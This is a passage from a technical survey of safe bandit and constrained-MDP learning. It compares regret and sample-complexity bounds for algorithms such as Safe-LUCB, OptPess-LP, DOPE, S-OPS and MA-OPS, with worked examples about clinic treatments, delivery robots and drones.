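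The regret bound has two parts. The first, called safety complexity, depends on how much more the safe strategy loses than the safe optimum. Over 10,000 rounds, this part is ten times as large when the difference is 0.5 per round as when it is 0.05. The second, called bandit complexity, depends on the total loss of the safe optimum and would exist even without a safety constraint.

In the table, Δ is the root-mean-square difference in loss between the safe strategy and the safe optimum, and ω is the average loss of the safe optimum. The table omits logarithmic factors and constants.

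| | Rewards or losses | Upper bound | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pacchiano and colleagues, 2020 | Random | √(KT)/d | Larger of √(KT) and 1/d² |
| Pacchiano and colleagues, 2024 | Random | (1 + (1−r₀)/d)·√(KT) | Larger of √(KT) and (1−r₀)/d² |
| Genalti and colleagues | Adversarial | KΔ√T/ρ + √(KωT)/ρ | Δ√T/ρ + √(ωT) |

The lower bound of Genalti and colleagues contains Δ√T/ρ, so with adversarial losses the √T term grows as the Slater margin ρ shrinks. They conjecture that the factor 1/ρ in the bandit part of their upper bound is unnecessary. Their main analysis assumes that the learner knows the strategy with the largest slack, which makes the initial margin d equal to ρ. When d is smaller than ρ, a learner can first search for a safer baseline. Zuo and Stradi's lower bound of order √T/ρ + 1/(dρ), discussed in the next section, includes the regret from that search.

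### When every single action must be safe

The mixing rule limits the average cost over the clinic's random choice of treatment. Patients who receive the new treatment still incur its full cost, which may be 0.8 when the threshold τ is 0.5. A stricter constraint requires every treatment the clinic gives to have an expected cost of at most τ.

Pacchiano and colleagues point out that this problem has no solution if the treatments are unrelated. The learner learns nothing about the other treatments from trials of the baseline, and the first trial of any other treatment might break the constraint. A learner that cannot ask for help has to stay with the baseline forever, and if a better safe treatment exists, the learner's regret grows in proportion to T.

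Learning becomes possible when actions are related. In a linear bandit, an action is a list of D numbers, such as the doses of D drugs, and its expected reward and cost are weighted sums of these numbers with unknown weights. Trials of small doses then provide information about larger ones. Suppose a drug at dose x has side effects of a·x, the limit is 0.5, and the doctors know only that a is at most 2. Doses up to 0.25 are then known to be safe. If trials at these doses show that a lies between 0.9 and 1.1, the doctors know that doses up to 0.5/1.1 ≈ 0.45 are safe.

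Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis (2019), in *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints*, analysed a version in which the same unknown weights determine both the loss and the constraint, and the learner observes only the loss. Their algorithm, Safe-LUCB, starts with T′ rounds of random actions from a set known to be safe. In each later round, it chooses among the actions that are safe under every plausible value of the weights, taking the one with the lowest loss under the most favourable of those values.

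The algorithm's regret depends on whether the safe optimum lies on the boundary of the constraint. Suppose a = 1, a higher dose is always more beneficial, and the strongest available dose is 0.4. The best dose then has a slack of 0.1, and the estimates above already certify it as safe. From then on, the algorithm performs like an unconstrained one. Amani and colleagues prove that if the slack is positive and the learner knows its size, an initial phase of order log T is enough, and regret is of order √T log T. The length of this phase scales as one over the square of the slack.

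If stronger doses are available, the best safe dose is exactly 0.5. No finite amount of data can certify it, so the learner always stays slightly below. The guaranteed accuracy after the initial phase is of order 1/√T′, and the bound assumes a shortfall of this size in each remaining round. Ignoring constants, the regret bound is

T′ + T/√T′

For a million rounds, the two regret terms are about 1,000 and 31,600 with an initial phase of 1,000 rounds, and 100,000 and 3,200 with one of 100,000 rounds. A phase of 10,000 rounds balances them at 10,000 each. The best length is of order T^(2/3), which gives regret of order T^(2/3) log T. The same bound applies if the learner does not know the slack. Amani and colleagues also tried estimating the slack during the initial phase and ending the phase early when the slack was large. This lowered regret in simulations, but they did not prove a separate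 bound for it.

The slack in this result is measured at the safe optimum, whereas the margin d is measured at the baseline. Zuo and Stradi note that the optimum can have zero slack even when the baseline has plenty.

Later algorithms removed the T^(2/3) term by continuing to learn about the constraint throughout the run. Pacchiano and colleagues prove a bound of order (1 + (1−r₀)/d)·D√T wherever the optimum lies. Their learner moves from the baseline towards promising actions as far as it can certify to be safe, and each step provides data about that direction. If the dose in the example falls short by 1/√t in round t, the total shortfall over a million rounds is about 2,000 instead of 10,000. The proof assumes that every action on the straight line between the baseline and any available action is also available, as when a doctor can reduce a dose.

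Their learner observes a noisy measurement of the cost in each round and Amani and colleagues' learner does not, so the rates are not directly comparable. For the original setting without cost measurements, *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2020) describes a modified algorithm with regret of order √T log T.

*Directional Optimism for Safe Linear Bandits* (Hutchinson, Turan and Alizadeh, 2023) treats the problem as choosing a direction, such as the proportions in which to combine several drugs. The algorithm finds the combination that would be best if rewards and costs were as favourable as the data allow, then scales down the whole dose until it is safe under the least favourable costs the data allow. The general regret bound is again of order D√T, multiplied by one over the threshold.

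They obtain better rates in special cases. If the learner can only choose among finitely many directions, another of their algorithms achieves √(DT). If every safe action in any other direction earns at least a known amount Δ less than the optimum, the bound is D²/Δ + √T, because the learner soon identifies the best direction and then only has to learn how far it can safely go in that direction. With ten drugs, Δ = 0.1 and a million rounds, D√T is 10,000 and D²/Δ + √T is 2,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

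### Conservative bandits

Unlike the problems above, conservative bandits, which Wu and colleagues introduced in 2016, let the learner carry unused slack into later rounds. After every round, the learner's total expected reward must be at least 1 − α times what the baseline would have earned by then. A company might use such a rule to keep revenue close to its current level while testing new versions of a website.

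Suppose the baseline earns a reward of 0.5 per round and α = 0.1, so the learner must average at least 0.45. Each baseline round adds 0.05 to its surplus over that minimum. An untested option might earn nothing, which would reduce the surplus by 0.45, so the learner plays the baseline nine times before its first experiment. Once it has found an option that earns 0.7, each round of that option adds 0.25 and the learner no longer needs the baseline, so the baseline rounds come early.

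Their total number has a limit that does not depend on T. Suppose the best option earns 0.7 and the learner can certify that its first m exploring rounds earned at least 0.7m − 2√m in total. With n baseline rounds, the constraint requires

0.7m − 2√m + 0.5n ≥ 0.45(m + n), or n ≥ (2√m − 0.25m)/0.05

The right side reaches its maximum of 80 at m = 16 and falls to zero at m = 64. The learner therefore never needs more than 80 baseline rounds, which add 80 × 0.2 = 16 to its regret, however long the run lasts. With α = 0.01, the maximum is about 976 baseline rounds, which add about 195.

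For K unrelated options, the certified shortfall is of order √(Km), and the same calculation gives total regret of order √(KT) + K/(αr₀), up to logarithmic factors. The safety constraint here therefore adds the term K/(αr₀), whereas a limit on each round can multiply the √T term by 1/d.

The constraint is also much weaker. A learner that has earned 0.7 per round for 10,000 rounds has built up a surplus of 2,500, so it could then earn nothing for more than 5,500 rounds without violating the constraint. This may be acceptable when the constraint protects revenue, but it would not be if the constraint were meant to prevent injuries.

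Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee (2025), in *Conservative Contextual Bandits*, extended the approach to problems where the options' features change from round to round and affect the outcome in nonlinear ways. They state the problem in terms of costs, so the learner's total must stay below 1 + α times the baseline's. A prediction model, such as a neural network, estimates the cost of each option. The algorithm usually proposes the option with the lowest prediction and gives every other option a probability of

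1/(K + γ · predicted extra cost)

where γ controls exploration. With three options and γ = 20, an option with a predicted extra cost of 0.1 has a probability of 0.2, and one with an extra cost of 0.5 has a probability of 0.08. Before playing the proposed option, the algorithm adds up the predicted costs of all exploring rounds, the known costs of the baseline rounds and an allowance for prediction errors. If the sum exceeds the limit, it plays the baseline.

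With neural networks, regret is of order √(KT) + K/α up to logarithmic factors. The safety constraint adds regret that grows with log T, because the allowance has to cover the network's accumulated prediction errors. In the linear case, which Kazerouni and colleagues solved in 2017, the added regret does not grow with T. Deb and colleagues assume that the baseline's expected losses are known and never close to zero. The 1/α rate also requires the baseline to be worse than the best option by some minimum amount in every round. Without that minimum, the bound on the number of fallback rounds grows as 1/α².

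### Conservative learning from comparisons

People can often say which of two options they prefer but cannot rate either one reliably. Developers fine-tune language models on such comparisons. In a dueling bandit, the learner shows a user two items in each round and observes only which one the user chooses. In *Conservative Dueling Bandits*, Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee (2026) require that the better of the two items be nearly as good as a trusted baseline item, on average over all rounds so far. They score an item by its probability of beating the best available item, so the highest score is 0.5.

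Comparisons show only how much better one item is than another, so the learner may stay uncertain about the absolute quality of its choices however much data it collects. Deb and colleagues show that the safety test of an earlier conservative algorithm, CLUCB, can therefore lead to regret that grows in proportion to T, even if the learner knows exactly how good the baseline is. Falling back on the baseline is also a problem, because comparing it with itself has a 50% chance of either outcome and gives the learner no information.

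Their algorithm for linear problems tests safety by bounding how far a pair falls short of the best item. When it rejects a pair, it shows the baseline with the plausible item expected to give the most information. This new pair is safe whichever item joins the baseline, because only the better of the two counts. The comparison also tests at least half of the uncertainty that the rejected pair would have tested, so the learner keeps improving its estimates.

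Suppose the baseline's score is 0.4 and α = 0.1, so the pairs must average at least 0.36. Each fallback pair adds at least 0.04 to the learner's surplus above this minimum. If the learner can only guarantee a score of 0.25 for a new pair, showing it uses up 0.11 of the surplus, which takes three fallback rounds to build. Once the learner can guarantee 0.36 for a new pair, it can show that pair without using any surplus.

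Regret is of order D√T plus a term of order D²/α² that does not grow with T, ignoring logarithmic factors and constants that describe how users choose. In experiments on synthetic data, this algorithm and a version for nonlinear problems met the constraint in every round. The same methods without the safety test violated the constraint early in nearly all settings. The safety test raised regret moderately, mostly where the constraint was tight.

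## Regret in constrained MDPs with zero violation

In a bandit problem, the learner can measure an option's cost by trying it. In a constrained MDP, a policy's cost also depends on the states it leads to, so the learner must also allow for errors in its estimated transition probabilities. A small error in the estimates for an early step can make the learner miss that a policy leads to states where every later step is costly. The main methods below keep the expected total cost of every episode within a threshold b, with high probability, and start from a baseline policy with an initial margin d below b. An episode has H steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and there are S states and A actions.

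### The first method with zero violation

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, achieved regret of order √T with zero violation and unknown transition probabilities. Like the bandit learners of the previous section, their algorithm, OptPess-LP, is optimistic about reward and pessimistic about cost. After n visits to a state–action pair, it raises the pair's estimated cost by

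(1 + HS)/√n

up to a logarithmic factor. The 1 covers uncertainty about the cost itself. The HS covers the transitions, because each of S next states may be more likely than estimated by about 1/√n, and the rest of the episode can cost up to H.

In each episode, OptPess-LP uses a linear program to find the policy with the highest optimistic reward among those whose pessimistic cost is at most b. Early on, even the baseline's pessimistic cost may exceed b, so the learner plays the baseline until that cost is at least d/2 below b.

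This can take millions of episodes. With H = 10 and S = 20, the allowance is 201/√n per step, or 2,010/√n per episode. If d = 1 and the baseline visits the same ten state–action pairs in every episode, the per-episode allowance has to fall to 0.5, which takes about 16 million episodes even without the logarithmic factor.

### Smaller allowances for uncertainty

Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues implemented OptPess-LP in *DOPE* (2021) and found that it played the baseline for long stretches while its regret grew linearly. One of their tasks had only three states, two actions and six steps, with a threshold of 3 and a baseline cost of 0.6. By the rule above, OptPess-LP would play the baseline for about 200,000 episodes on this task before trying anything else, even if the designers accepted a 10% chance that the guarantee fails.

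DOPE uses narrower ranges for the transition probabilities than OptPess-LP does. The width of each range depends mainly on √(p(1−p)/n), where p is the estimated probability, so the range for a nearly certain transition is narrow. Summed over all next states, these widths grow at most as √S, whereas OptPess-LP's grow as S. DOPE also encourages exploration by planning with the most favourable transition model that fits the data. Its cost allowance is large enough to offset this extra optimism.

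In simulations with 20 runs per task, DOPE stopped using the baseline policy much earlier than OptPess-LP, and its regret then grew roughly as √T. Neither algorithm violated the constraint. On a media-streaming task, an algorithm without pessimism about cost learned fastest but violated the constraint significantly.

Bura and colleagues also varied the baseline and found that less cautious baselines led to somewhat lower regret, even though their smaller d makes the bound, which is proportional to 1/d, larger. This is probably because a less cautious baseline earns more reward, so each episode that uses it adds less regret. The bound doesn't reflect this because it counts the largest possible loss for every baseline episode.

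*Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2024) reduced the regret bound's dependence on the episode length H with an algorithm called DOPE+. DOPE's allowance treats the future cost as uncertain by up to H at each of the H steps, and bounding the variance of each step separately in this way gives a total of order H³. But the total cost of an episode is at most about H, so its variance, which is the sum of the variances from the separate steps, is at most of order H². Using this tighter bound reduces the regret bound by a factor of √H. In the main term of the allowance, the coefficient changes from 2H to 8√H, which is smaller only for episodes longer than 16 steps.

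The leading terms of the three regret bounds are

- OptPess-LP: (H³/d)·√(S³AT)
- DOPE: (H³/d)·S√(AT)
- DOPE+: (H^2.5/d)·S√(AT)

When H = 10, S = 20, A = 4 and d = 1, regret cannot exceed 10 per episode. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the three bounds improve on this trivial limit only after about 320 million, 16 million and 1.6 million episodes respectively. The best known lower bound for learning without a constraint, H^1.5·√(SAT), is 45 times smaller than the bound for DOPE+.

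Yu and colleagues compared DOPE+ with DOPE on a three-state task with 30 steps per episode. Over 200,000 episodes, DOPE+ had lower regret and neither algorithm violated the constraint. However, the experiment probably used smaller allowances than the theorem requires, so the absence of violations is an empirical result rather than a consequence of the theorem. One term of the theoretical allowance is at least 10,000·H²S²/n, which is still above 400 per step after 200,000 visits. No policy could pass the cost test with an allowance that large, so the learner would have played the baseline throughout.

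### Rewards that change between episodes

In *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2025) let the rewards change arbitrarily from one episode to the next, while the transition probabilities and average costs stay fixed. They measure regret against the best single safe policy in hindsight. Their algorithm, S-OPS, selects a candidate from the policies that would be safe under the most favourable estimates. It then computes the candidate's highest plausible cost and uses the mixing rule to combine the candidate with the baseline.

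For a margin d below 1, the original regret bound was of order √T/d². Zuo and Stradi later proved a bound of order √T/d for the same algorithm. The original proof counted the effect of a small margin twice, because a small margin makes exploring episodes rare and also requires many baseline episodes for each exploring episode. The new proof avoids this with the rearranged mixing rule from the previous section, which relates the number of baseline episodes to the excess cost of the candidates the learner runs. With d = 0.01, the factor in front of √T falls from 10,000 to 100.

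### Searching for a safer baseline

The initial margin may be much smaller than the largest slack any policy could provide. Suppose a delivery robot may spend at most half of each trip, on average, on crowded pavements. On its known route it spends 49% of the trip there, so the initial margin d is 0.01. On the least intrusive route it would spend 40%, so the Slater margin ρ is 0.1, but the robot does not know which route that is.

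Zuo and Stradi's algorithm MA-OPS first searches for a policy with a large margin, without violating the constraint, and only then starts to minimise regret:

1. It finds the policy with the largest slack under the most favourable costs and transition probabilities that fit the data. This optimistic slack is at least ρ, with high probability. If the initial margin is already at least half of it, the search ends and the learner keeps its baseline.
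2. Otherwise, it computes the new policy's slack under the least favourable costs and transition probabilities. If this pessimistic slack is at least half of the optimistic slack, the policy becomes the new baseline and the search ends.
3. If neither test succeeds, it mixes the policy with the old baseline so that the expected cost stays within the threshold. Once the policy has run for one episode, MA-OPS updates its estimates and returns to the first step.
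4. After the search, it runs S-OPS from the chosen baseline for the remaining episodes.

Suppose the robot has found the least intrusive route but knows only that its cost is between 0.3 and 0.6. The optimistic slack is 0.2 and the pessimistic slack is −0.1, so the search continues, and the mixing rule requires ten trips on the old route for each trip on the new one. When the range has narrowed to 0.36–0.44, the new route is certainly safe and needs no mixing, but the search continues because the pessimistic slack of 0.06 is less than half the optimistic slack of 0.14. At 0.37–0.43, the pessimistic slack of 0.07 is more than half the optimistic slack of 0.13, so the search ends. The robot now has a baseline with a known margin of 0.07, seven times the original.

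The stopping rule ensures that the new margin is at least ρ/2 and also limits the length of the search. While the search continues, the gap between the optimistic and pessimistic slack exceeds ρ/2. This gap is typically of order 1/√n after n exploring episodes, so the search needs about 1/ρ² exploring episodes. The gaps over these episodes add up to about 1/ρ, which is the most excess cost the old baseline has to offset. Each baseline episode offsets d, so about 1/(dρ) of them are needed. In the example, that means roughly 100 exploring episodes and 1,000 baseline episodes, ignoring constants and problem size.

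The total regret of MA-OPS is of order

√T/ρ + 1/(dρ)

For T = 1,000,000, d = 0.01 and ρ = 0.1, the two terms are 10,000 and 1,000. A method whose regret scales as √T/d has a corresponding term of 100,000.

These figures compare only the effect of the margins. The full bound multiplies the first term by H²N√A and the second by H²N³A, where N is the number of states, counting each state once for every step at which it can occur. Suppose episodes have ten steps, with 20 possible states at each step and four actions, and the margins are scaled up to 0.1 and 1 to match the higher possible cost. After a million episodes, the two terms are 40 million and 32 billion, although regret cannot exceed 10 million. The bound describes how regret grows with T and the margins, but it doesn't predict the regret of a run of this length. Zuo and Stradi report no experiments.

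### Why safe learners cannot avoid these terms

Zuo and Stradi also prove a lower bound of the same order for any algorithm that keeps every episode safe with high probability. The proof uses two pairs of problems. Within each pair, a safe learner cannot distinguish the two problems quickly enough, so it has to take precautions that are unnecessary in one of them. The proof needs only one-step episodes with three actions, so the delivery robot can again serve as the example, now choosing among three routes.

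In the first pair of problems, a fast route earns 0.5 more per trip than either the known route or a cautious one. The known route has a safety cost of 0.49 and the cautious route 0.4. The fast route's safety cost is exactly 0.5 in the first problem, which makes it safe, and 0.500125 in the second. In the second problem, the robot has to take another route on at least 0.12% of trips to bring the average down to 0.5. It would need tens of millions of trips to detect the difference, so over a million trips it must take other routes that often in both problems. This loses about 620 in reward in the first problem, where the precaution is unnecessary.

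The loss depends on ρ because the cautious route's slack offsets the fast route's possible excess. If the cautious route's cost were 0.49, and ρ therefore 0.01, the robot would have to avoid the fast route on 1.2% of trips and would lose about 6,200. For a longer run, the proof uses a smaller cost difference, of order 1/√T, which the learner still cannot detect. The total loss from the required precautions is then of order √T/ρ.

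The second pair produces the term 1/(dρ). The known route has a reward of 0, and two new routes have a reward of 1 each. One new route has a cost of 0.4 and the other 0.7, but the robot does not know which is which. Until it finds out, its behaviour has to be safe in both cases. If it divides its exploring trips equally between the new routes, their average cost is 0.55, so it can use them on at most one trip in six. With d = 0.001 instead of 0.01, it could use them on at most one trip in 51.

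To tell the two new routes apart, the robot needs a number of exploring trips proportional to 1/ρ². Each exploring trip requires a number of trips on the known route roughly proportional to ρ/d, so the robot earns nothing on about 1/(dρ) trips. This loss stops once the robot knows the better route.

The rewards in both pairs are fixed, so the lower bound also applies to problems with random rewards. Pacchiano and colleagues' bandit results had left open whether the √T term must grow there as the margin shrinks, and these examples show that it must.

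A starting policy with little slack thus adds a one-off amount of regret, while a small Slater margin slows learning throughout. If the robot's starting policy had a slack of 0.001, the one-off term would rise from 1,000 to 10,000 and the recurring term would stay at 10,000. If no route had a slack above 0.01, the recurring term would be 100,000 after a million trips and a million after 100 million trips.

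### What zero violation permits

As in the clinic example, the mixing rule limits only the expected cost before the random draw, so MA-OPS and S-OPS may run an unsafe policy in a particular episode. At the start of the search, MA-OPS mixes the baseline with a policy that picks actions at random and might have the maximum cost of 1. In the robot example, the mixing rule gives this policy a probability of 1/51, so the robot moves at random for the whole trip on about one trip in 51. Those trips still count as safe under the theorem.

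Stradi and colleagues reject older guarantees that let safe episodes offset unsafe ones, because avoiding a collision does not repair an earlier crash. But the mixing rule similarly lets safe outcomes offset unsafe ones across the possible results of a random draw. This is reasonable if the constraint limits energy use or time on crowded pavements, though it would be hard to defend if the constraint limited serious injuries.

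OptPess-LP, DOPE and DOPE+ also limit only the expected cost of an episode, although they do not choose at random between a baseline policy and a candidate policy.

All these guarantees require a strictly safe baseline whose cost the designers know or can bound. If they believed the robot's known route cost 0.49 when it really cost 0.52, the robot would violate the constraint from the first trip. Most of the proofs assume the exact cost is known, but MA-OPS needs only an upper bound. Stradi and colleagues cite a 2022 proof by Bernasconi and colleagues that, without further assumptions, no algorithm can combine safety in every round with regret that grows more slowly than T, even in simple bandit problems.

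The bound also diverges as d approaches 0. With ρ = 0.1, the one-off term reaches a million when d is 0.00001, so the search could take up the whole run. At d = 0, the baseline has no slack to offset any risk, so the mixing rule never selects a policy that might be unsafe. The term √T/ρ exceeds T when ρ is below 1/√T, which is 0.001 for a million episodes.

### Learning without a baseline

If no safe policy is known, the learner has to accept some violations. Stradi and colleagues' algorithm CV-OPS requires only that a strictly safe policy exists. It begins with a search in which one learning algorithm chooses policies to reduce the violation and another shifts weight to the constraint that these policies violate most. The search stops once the observed slack is too large to be explained by learning errors and chance. CV-OPS then switches to S-OPS, with a random choice among all the policies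 played so far as the baseline. This baseline has a margin of at least ρ/2.

Violations can occur during the search, but with high probability none occur afterwards. Ignoring problem size, the bound on the search length is of order 1/ρ⁴, which is 10,000 episodes for ρ = 0.1 and 100 million for ρ = 0.01. Stradi and colleagues note that a better learning algorithm for the search could reduce this to 1/ρ².

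Liu and colleagues' second algorithm, OptPess-PrimalDual, requires knowing a cost below the threshold that some policy can achieve, but not the policy itself. It optimizes reward minus a cost penalty that rises after violations. Estimation errors could otherwise lead to a total violation of order √T, so the algorithm tightens the threshold by an amount that shrinks roughly as 1/√t, which creates enough slack to cancel this growth. Liu and colleagues prove that the remaining total does not grow with T. But later safe episodes offset earlier unsafe ones in this total, so the bound does not limit the harm done early in training.

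A third option is to let the total violation grow with the length of the run. SV-OPS, another algorithm by Stradi and colleagues, selects policies that are safe under optimistic estimates and does not mix them with a baseline. Its regret and total violation are both of order √T, regardless of the margin ρ. Stradi and colleagues also prove that any algorithm whose violation grows more slowly than √T, even if the violation is not zero, has regret of at least order √T/ρ on some problems.

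The table shows how the bounds depend on T and the margins when the margins are below 1. It omits logarithms and the dependence on problem size. For OptPess-PrimalDual, d is the difference between the threshold and the known achievable cost.

| Algorithm | Rewards | Known at the start | Regret | Total violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OptPess-LP | Random | Safe baseline and its cost | √T/d + 1/d² | 0 |
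| DOPE | Random | Safe baseline and its cost | √T/d for large T | 0 |
| DOPE+ | Random | Safe baseline and its cost | √T/d + 1/d² | 0 |
| S-OPS | Adversarial | Safe baseline and a bound on its cost | √T/d | 0 |
| MA-OPS | Adversarial | Safe baseline and a bound on its cost | √T/ρ + 1/(dρ) | 0 |
| CV-OPS | Adversarial | A strictly safe policy exists | √T/ρ² + 1/ρ⁴ | 1/ρ⁴ |
| OptPess-PrimalDual | Random | An achievable cost below the threshold | √T/d + 1/d² | 1/d², net of safe episodes |
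| SV-OPS | Adversarial | A safe policy exists | √T | √T |

### Large state spaces and limits at every step

The algorithms above keep separate statistics for each state and action, which is impractical when there are very many states. A linear CMDP describes each state–action pair by D numbers, called features, and assumes that rewards, costs and transition probabilities are linear in them. The learner can then use experience in one state to learn about others with similar features.

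*Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) gave the first algorithm for this setting that combines zero violation in every episode, regret of order √T over T episodes, and a practical amount of computation. The best earlier algorithm allowed violations of order √T, and its number of operations grew as T^H, where H is the number of steps per episode. For 1,000 episodes of ten steps, T^H is 10³⁰.

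Their algorithm plays the baseline by itself only until its estimate of the baseline's cost is precise enough for some mixture of the baseline and the safe optimum to pass the pessimistic test. They first prove for a bandit version that the number of rounds this takes grows only logarithmically with T and in proportion to 1/d². Suppose the margin is 0.1 and the test adds 0.02 to the baseline's cost and 0.32 to that of the safe optimum. The mixture can then give the safe optimum a weight of 0.08/(0.08 + 0.32) = 0.2. If more data reduced the added amounts to 0 and 0.1, the weight could be 0.5.

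The algorithm never computes this mixture, which appears only in the proof. It searches for a policy that balances estimated reward, cost and uncertainty. Each action's probability rises with its combined score, and a single number sets the weight of safety. The algorithm finds a suitable value for this number by repeatedly halving the search range. The amount of computation does not grow with the number of states.

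The regret bound over T episodes is of order √(D⁵H⁸T)/d, plus a term of order 1/d² that is constant in T. It does not depend on the number of states, but it grows quickly with the number of features D and the number of steps per episode H. With D = 10, H = 10 and d = 1, the leading term falls below the maximum possible regret only after about 100 billion episodes, even ignoring constants and logarithms.

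Some designers need a limit on every step rather than on the total. For this case, Kitamura and colleagues report a bound by Roknilamouki and colleagues of order √(D³H⁴T)/d, also for linear CMDPs. It is smaller than the episode-wise bound by a factor of DH², which is 1,000 for ten features and ten steps. The proof assumes that the learner knows a safe action, whose margin is d.

The two bounds, however, use different benchmarks. Suppose a drone may use 5 units of energy over a ten-step episode. A policy that uses 0.9 in one step and 0.2 in each of the others needs only 2.7, but it violates a limit of 0.5 per step. If every good route includes a step like this, the best policy under the step-wise limit earns less than the best policy under the episode-wise limit. A learner with low regret under the step-wise limit can then earn less than one with higher regret under the episode-wise limit.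 Kitamura and colleagues describe step-wise limits as potentially too conservative for a drone, which can tolerate brief high energy use but not an empty battery.

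## How many samples a strictly safe policy requires

The learners in the previous section had to satisfy the constraint in every training episode. If the designers have a realistic simulator, failures during training do no harm, and only the policy they deploy has to be safe. The number of samples they need then depends on how strictly that policy must meet the constraint.

Relaxed feasibility lets the learned policy's cost exceed the threshold by up to ε, while strict feasibility allows no excess. In both cases, the policy's reward must be within ε of the safe optimum.

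### The price of strictness

Vaswani and colleagues determined the number of simulator queries for both problems in a discounted CMDP with S states and A actions. Up to logarithmic factors, the relaxed problem takes

SA/((1−γ)³ε²)

queries and the strict one takes

SA/((1−γ)⁵ε²ρ²)

The relaxed figure is the same as for an MDP without a constraint, so a constraint adds almost nothing to the number of samples required if the policy may violate it slightly. The strict problem requires more samples by a factor of 1/((1−γ)²ρ²). Since a policy's total discounted cost is at most 1/(1−γ), the product (1−γ)ρ is the Slater margin as a share of the largest possible cost. The table shows the effect for γ = 0.9, ε = 1, 20 states and four actions, ignoring constants and logarithms.

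| Slater margin ρ | Share of largest possible cost | Queries, relaxed | Queries, strict | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 80,000 | 80,000 | 1 |
| 1 | 10% | 80,000 | 8 million | 100 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 80,000 | 800 million | 10,000 |

A margin of 10 is possible only if the threshold is 10, which no policy can exceed. A strictly safe policy therefore requires no extra samples only when the constraint has no effect.

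### Why the cost estimate must be so precise

Suppose the learner has found the best safe policy, whose cost is exactly at the threshold, but knows this cost only to within an error e. To be certain of meeting the constraint, it has to mix in the safest policy, which has a slack of ρ, with a probability of about e/ρ. The safest policy may earn up to 1/(1−γ) less, so the mixture loses up to e/((1−γ)ρ) in reward. To keep this loss below ε, the learner must estimate the cost to within

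e = ε(1−γ)ρ

With γ = 0.9, ρ = 1 and ε = 1, this tolerance is 0.1, ten times as strict as the relaxed problem requires. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so the learner needs 100 times as many samples. The √T/ρ term in Zuo and Stradi's lower bound on regret arises in the same way.

The additional samples improve the policy's reward rather than its safety. Designers who want a cost of at most 5 could set the threshold to 4.5 and solve the relaxed problem with ε = 0.5. The policy would then satisfy the original constraint, and with γ = 0.9 and ρ = 1 this would take about 320,000 queries instead of 32 million. But the reward of the best policy with a cost of at most 4.5 may be up to 0.5 × 10/1 = 5 below the safe optimum, a conservatism gap of half the largest possible reward.

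Vaswani and colleagues also prove a lower bound that matches their strict result up to logarithmic factors. The proof uses a family of nearly identical CMDPs in which one action in one state may have a slightly different transition probability. The learner has to sample every action in every state often enough to detect the difference. The lower bound applies when γ is close enough to 1 and ε is small enough. It describes the worst case, so a problem whose safe optimum has plenty of slack may need far fewer samples.

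### Tightening the constraint and solving

The algorithm behind both upper bounds works as follows:

1. It queries the simulator equally often for every state and action and estimates the transition probabilities.
2. For the strict problem, it tightens the threshold by an amount of order ε(1−γ)ρ. For the relaxed problem, it loosens the threshold by 3ε/8.
3. It solves an ordinary MDP in which the reward is the original reward minus λ times the cost. If the solution's estimated cost is above the adjusted threshold, it raises the multiplier λ, and otherwise it lowers it. It repeats this step many times.
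4. It returns a mixture of all the policies from step 3.

Loosening the threshold creates slack even if the true problem has almost none, so ρ does not appear in the relaxed bound. The strict version requires knowing ρ, but about SA/((1−γ)³ρ²) further queries are enough to estimate it to within a factor of two. This number of queries never exceeds the order of the main bound.

The proof must account for the algorithm using the same samples to choose its policies and to evaluate them. An earlier analysis by HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues obtained a relaxed bound that grows with S² instead of S. Vaswani and colleagues avoid the extra factor of S by rounding λ to a finite grid, so that step 3 can produce only finitely many MDPs. They also add a small random amount to each reward, which ensures that each of these MDPs has a clear best action in every state.

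A smaller margin also requires more computation. In the strict case, the number of repetitions of step 3 grows as 1/ρ⁴, so a margin one tenth as large requires 10,000 times as many.

As with the mixing rule, even the strict guarantee limits only the average cost over the mixture. With a threshold of 5, for example, the agent could choose with equal probability between a policy with a cost of 2 and one with a cost of 8.

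### Learning from episodes instead of a simulator

Without a simulator, the learner can sample a state only by reaching it. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu and colleagues, February 2026) shows that this need not make the problem harder. For episodes of H steps, its algorithm needs SAH³/ε² episodes for relaxed feasibility and SAH⁵/(ε²ρ²) for strict feasibility, up to logarithmic factors. With H = 10 and ρ = 1, strict feasibility again multiplies the bound by 100. The relaxed bound matches the lower bound for unconstrained MDPs. The strict bound matches Vaswani and colleagues' lower bound, which also applies without a simulator because a simulator can generate whole episodes.

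The strict bound follows from a bound on violations during training. After K episodes, the learner's average cost exceeds its working threshold by at most about √(SAH³/K). The algorithm sets the working threshold below the true one by a margin of ρε/(2H), which is 0.05 for H = 10, ρ = 1 and ε = 1. Once K is large enough for the average excess to fall below this margin, the average cost over all episodes meets the true threshold. Solving for K makes the strict bound larger than the relaxed one by a factor of H²/ρ².

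This method can be unsafe during data collection because it deliberately underestimates costs to encourage exploration. Early episodes may exceed the threshold, and later episodes below the threshold offset them. The policy it returns chooses at random among all the policies used in training. If the policies from the first 1% of training were unsafe, the deployed agent would still run one of them 1% of the time.

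The regret bounds in the previous section indicate how many more episodes are needed when data collection must also be safe. Dividing the leading term of DOPE+'s bound by the number of episodes gives an average loss of ε after about S²AH⁵/(d²ε²) episodes, all of them safe. With 20 states, this is 20 times Liu and colleagues' strict figure if the initial margin d equals ρ, and 2,000 times if d is a tenth of ρ. These are upper bounds, so the true difference may be smaller. The bound for MA-OPS also depends much less on d.

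### Average reward and several constraints

Some systems, such as power grids, run without episodes, and their operators care about the long-run average reward per step. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (Wei, Li and Yang, 2025) analyses this case for a learner that can sample from a simulator. *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (Buckley, Papathanasiou and Spanopoulos, 2025) extends Vaswani and colleagues' discounted result to m constraints. The table omits logarithmic factors.

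| Setting | Unit | Relaxed | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
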